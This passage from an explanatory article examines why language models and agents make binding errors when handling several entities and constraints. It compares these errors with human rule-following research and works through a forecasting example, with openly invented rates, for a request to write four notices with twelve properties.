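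The models rarely chose the wrong entity at first, but 18% of the tasks that began correctly went wrong later. In tasks with at least three scored actions, the error rate was 3% for the first two and 28% for the third. Forgetting may not fully explain the rise, because the last action in some tasks concerned a different entity, such as the account's owner.

The researchers also planted a wrong choice at the start of 1,280 runs to see whether it would persist. The agents took 907 wrong actions. When the software forced them to keep using the first choice, the number rose to 2,746. Such a lock is bound to preserve a planted error, but it had prevented drift when the agents made the first choice themselves. Having a second model reread the original request before each action reduced the wrong actions to 189, but the agents then asked for clarification far more often and completed slightly fewer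 tasks, 25% instead of 29%.

These are binding errors, since the agent applies an instruction to an entity it was not meant for. Most of the wrong choices had the same name as the intended entity or a similar one, and such similarity also causes swap errors in humans. But Suresh Babu and Indukuri did not include matched tasks with clearly different names, so their results do not show how much the similarity contributed.

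### Human limits on rules and instructions

Vasileva points out that models became unreliable beyond five or six constraints, which is close to the limit of human short-term memory, estimated at about seven units by George Miller and about four by Nelson Cowan. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. The figure for models depends on how difficult the constraints are, and GPT-4o mini could apply 37 replacement rules. It also depends on the 50% threshold, and most of the models fell below that with far fewer constraints. People in memory experiments also can't look back at the items, whereas a model still has access to the request.

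Research on how people follow rules is a closer comparison than research on how they remember lists. The psychologist John Duncan studied "goal neglect", in which people ignore a rule even though they can still repeat it when asked. In *Goal Neglect and Spearman's g* (2008), Duncan and colleagues found that people neglected rules more often when the full set of instructions was more complex. Making one part of the task more demanding at the moment of action did not increase neglect of another part. If models behave similarly, adding rules that never apply, such as a rule about prices for a text that mentions none, should make them omit other rules more often, rather than exchange details between rules.

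In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), a study of relational complexity, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others. People did clearly worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. This suggests that interdependent constraints should be harder for models than the same number of separate ones. For example, making each sentence longer than the two before it combined should be harder than including three given words. Performance on Vasileva's structural and ordering constraints did deteriorate faster than on the lexical ones, but they also required more tracking, so interdependence may not explain the difference.

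Memory for spoken instructions comes closest to the four notices. Susan Gathercole and colleagues asked children to carry out spoken instructions from memory, such as touching one coloured object and then putting another in a particular box. A child can remember every object and action but still swap the objects, putting the wrong one in the box. Counting these swaps separately from forgotten actions would allow a direct comparison with models.

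### Forecasting a request with twelve parts

Suppose someone asks for four notices, each with three properties: a language, a number of sentences and a reference code. The table gives two versions of the request.

| Notice | Different values | Repeated values |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | French, 2 sentences, code K41 | French, 4 sentences, code K41 |
| Museum | German, 4 sentences, code R73 | French, 6 sentences, code R73 |
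| Pool | Spanish, 6 sentences, code T28 | German, 4 sentences, code R73 |
| Library | Italian, 8 sentences, code V95 | German, 6 sentences, code K41 |

Both versions specify twelve properties and a total of 20 sentences. In the repeated version, any two notices share exactly one property, so it has many feature triplets, while the version with different values has none.

The simplest forecast uses only the number of parts. If a model gets everything right in 55% of other twelve-part requests, the forecast for both versions is 55%.

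A forecast from independent failures uses the difficulty of each property. Suppose that in requests of this size, leaving aside exchanges between notices, the model gets 99% of languages, 90% of sentence counts and 97% of codes right. Joint success is then

(0.99 × 0.90 × 0.97)⁴ ≈ 56%

A forecast from feature overlap adds the risk of exchanges. Four notices form six pairs, and each pair can exchange any of three properties, which gives 18 possible exchanges. With different values, all 18 cause visible errors. With repeated values, six of them exchange identical values, so only 12 do. If each exchange has a small probability s and v of them are visible, joint success is roughly

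0.56 × (1 − s)^v

With s at 0.5%, joint success is 51% with different values and 53% with repeated ones, so repetition alone helps slightly. But if shared features cause interference and raise s to 2%, joint success with repeated values falls to 44%. Lower joint success with repeated values than with different ones would therefore suggest interference.

Two more versions would help tell the forecasts apart. One replaces the sentence counts with an easier requirement, such as four different opening words, which the model gets right 99% of the time. The other keeps the different values but gives the notices similar names, such as the north gate, the north-east gate, the north door and the north-east door. The last column assumes that similar names also raise s to 2%. All the rates are invented to show how the forecasts differ.

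| Version | Number of parts | Independent failures | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | 55% | 56% | 51% |
| Easier property | 55% | 82% | 75% |
| Repeated values | 55% | 56% | 44% |
| Similar names | 55% | 56% | 39% |

To test these forecasts, researchers would give a model many requests of each kind and vary which notice gets which values. They would fix the forecasts in advance by using separate requests to measure the success rate of each property and the effect of the number of parts. They would need about 800 requests per version to distinguish 51% from 44% reliably.

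They should also check every property in every notice. *ScopeIF* (2026) has a useful scheme for this, which records the part of a response a constraint governs separately from what the constraint requires. The codes are the best evidence of an exchange, because a model that miscounts sentences can match another notice's number by chance but is very unlikely to invent another notice's code.

The pattern of exchanges would also help explain the failures. If features interfere separately, a code may move to another notice while the language and length stay in place. If the model confuses two notices, perhaps because their binding IDs are too similar, all three properties should move together. In that case, with similar names and s at 2%, joint success would be about 49%, because the six pairs would offer only six opportunities for an exchange instead of 18.

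The strongest models may write all four notices correctly almost every time. Researchers would then need to add notices, each still with three properties, until errors become common. They should rerun the four versions at every size and pad the shorter requests with irrelevant text so that length does not explain the difference.
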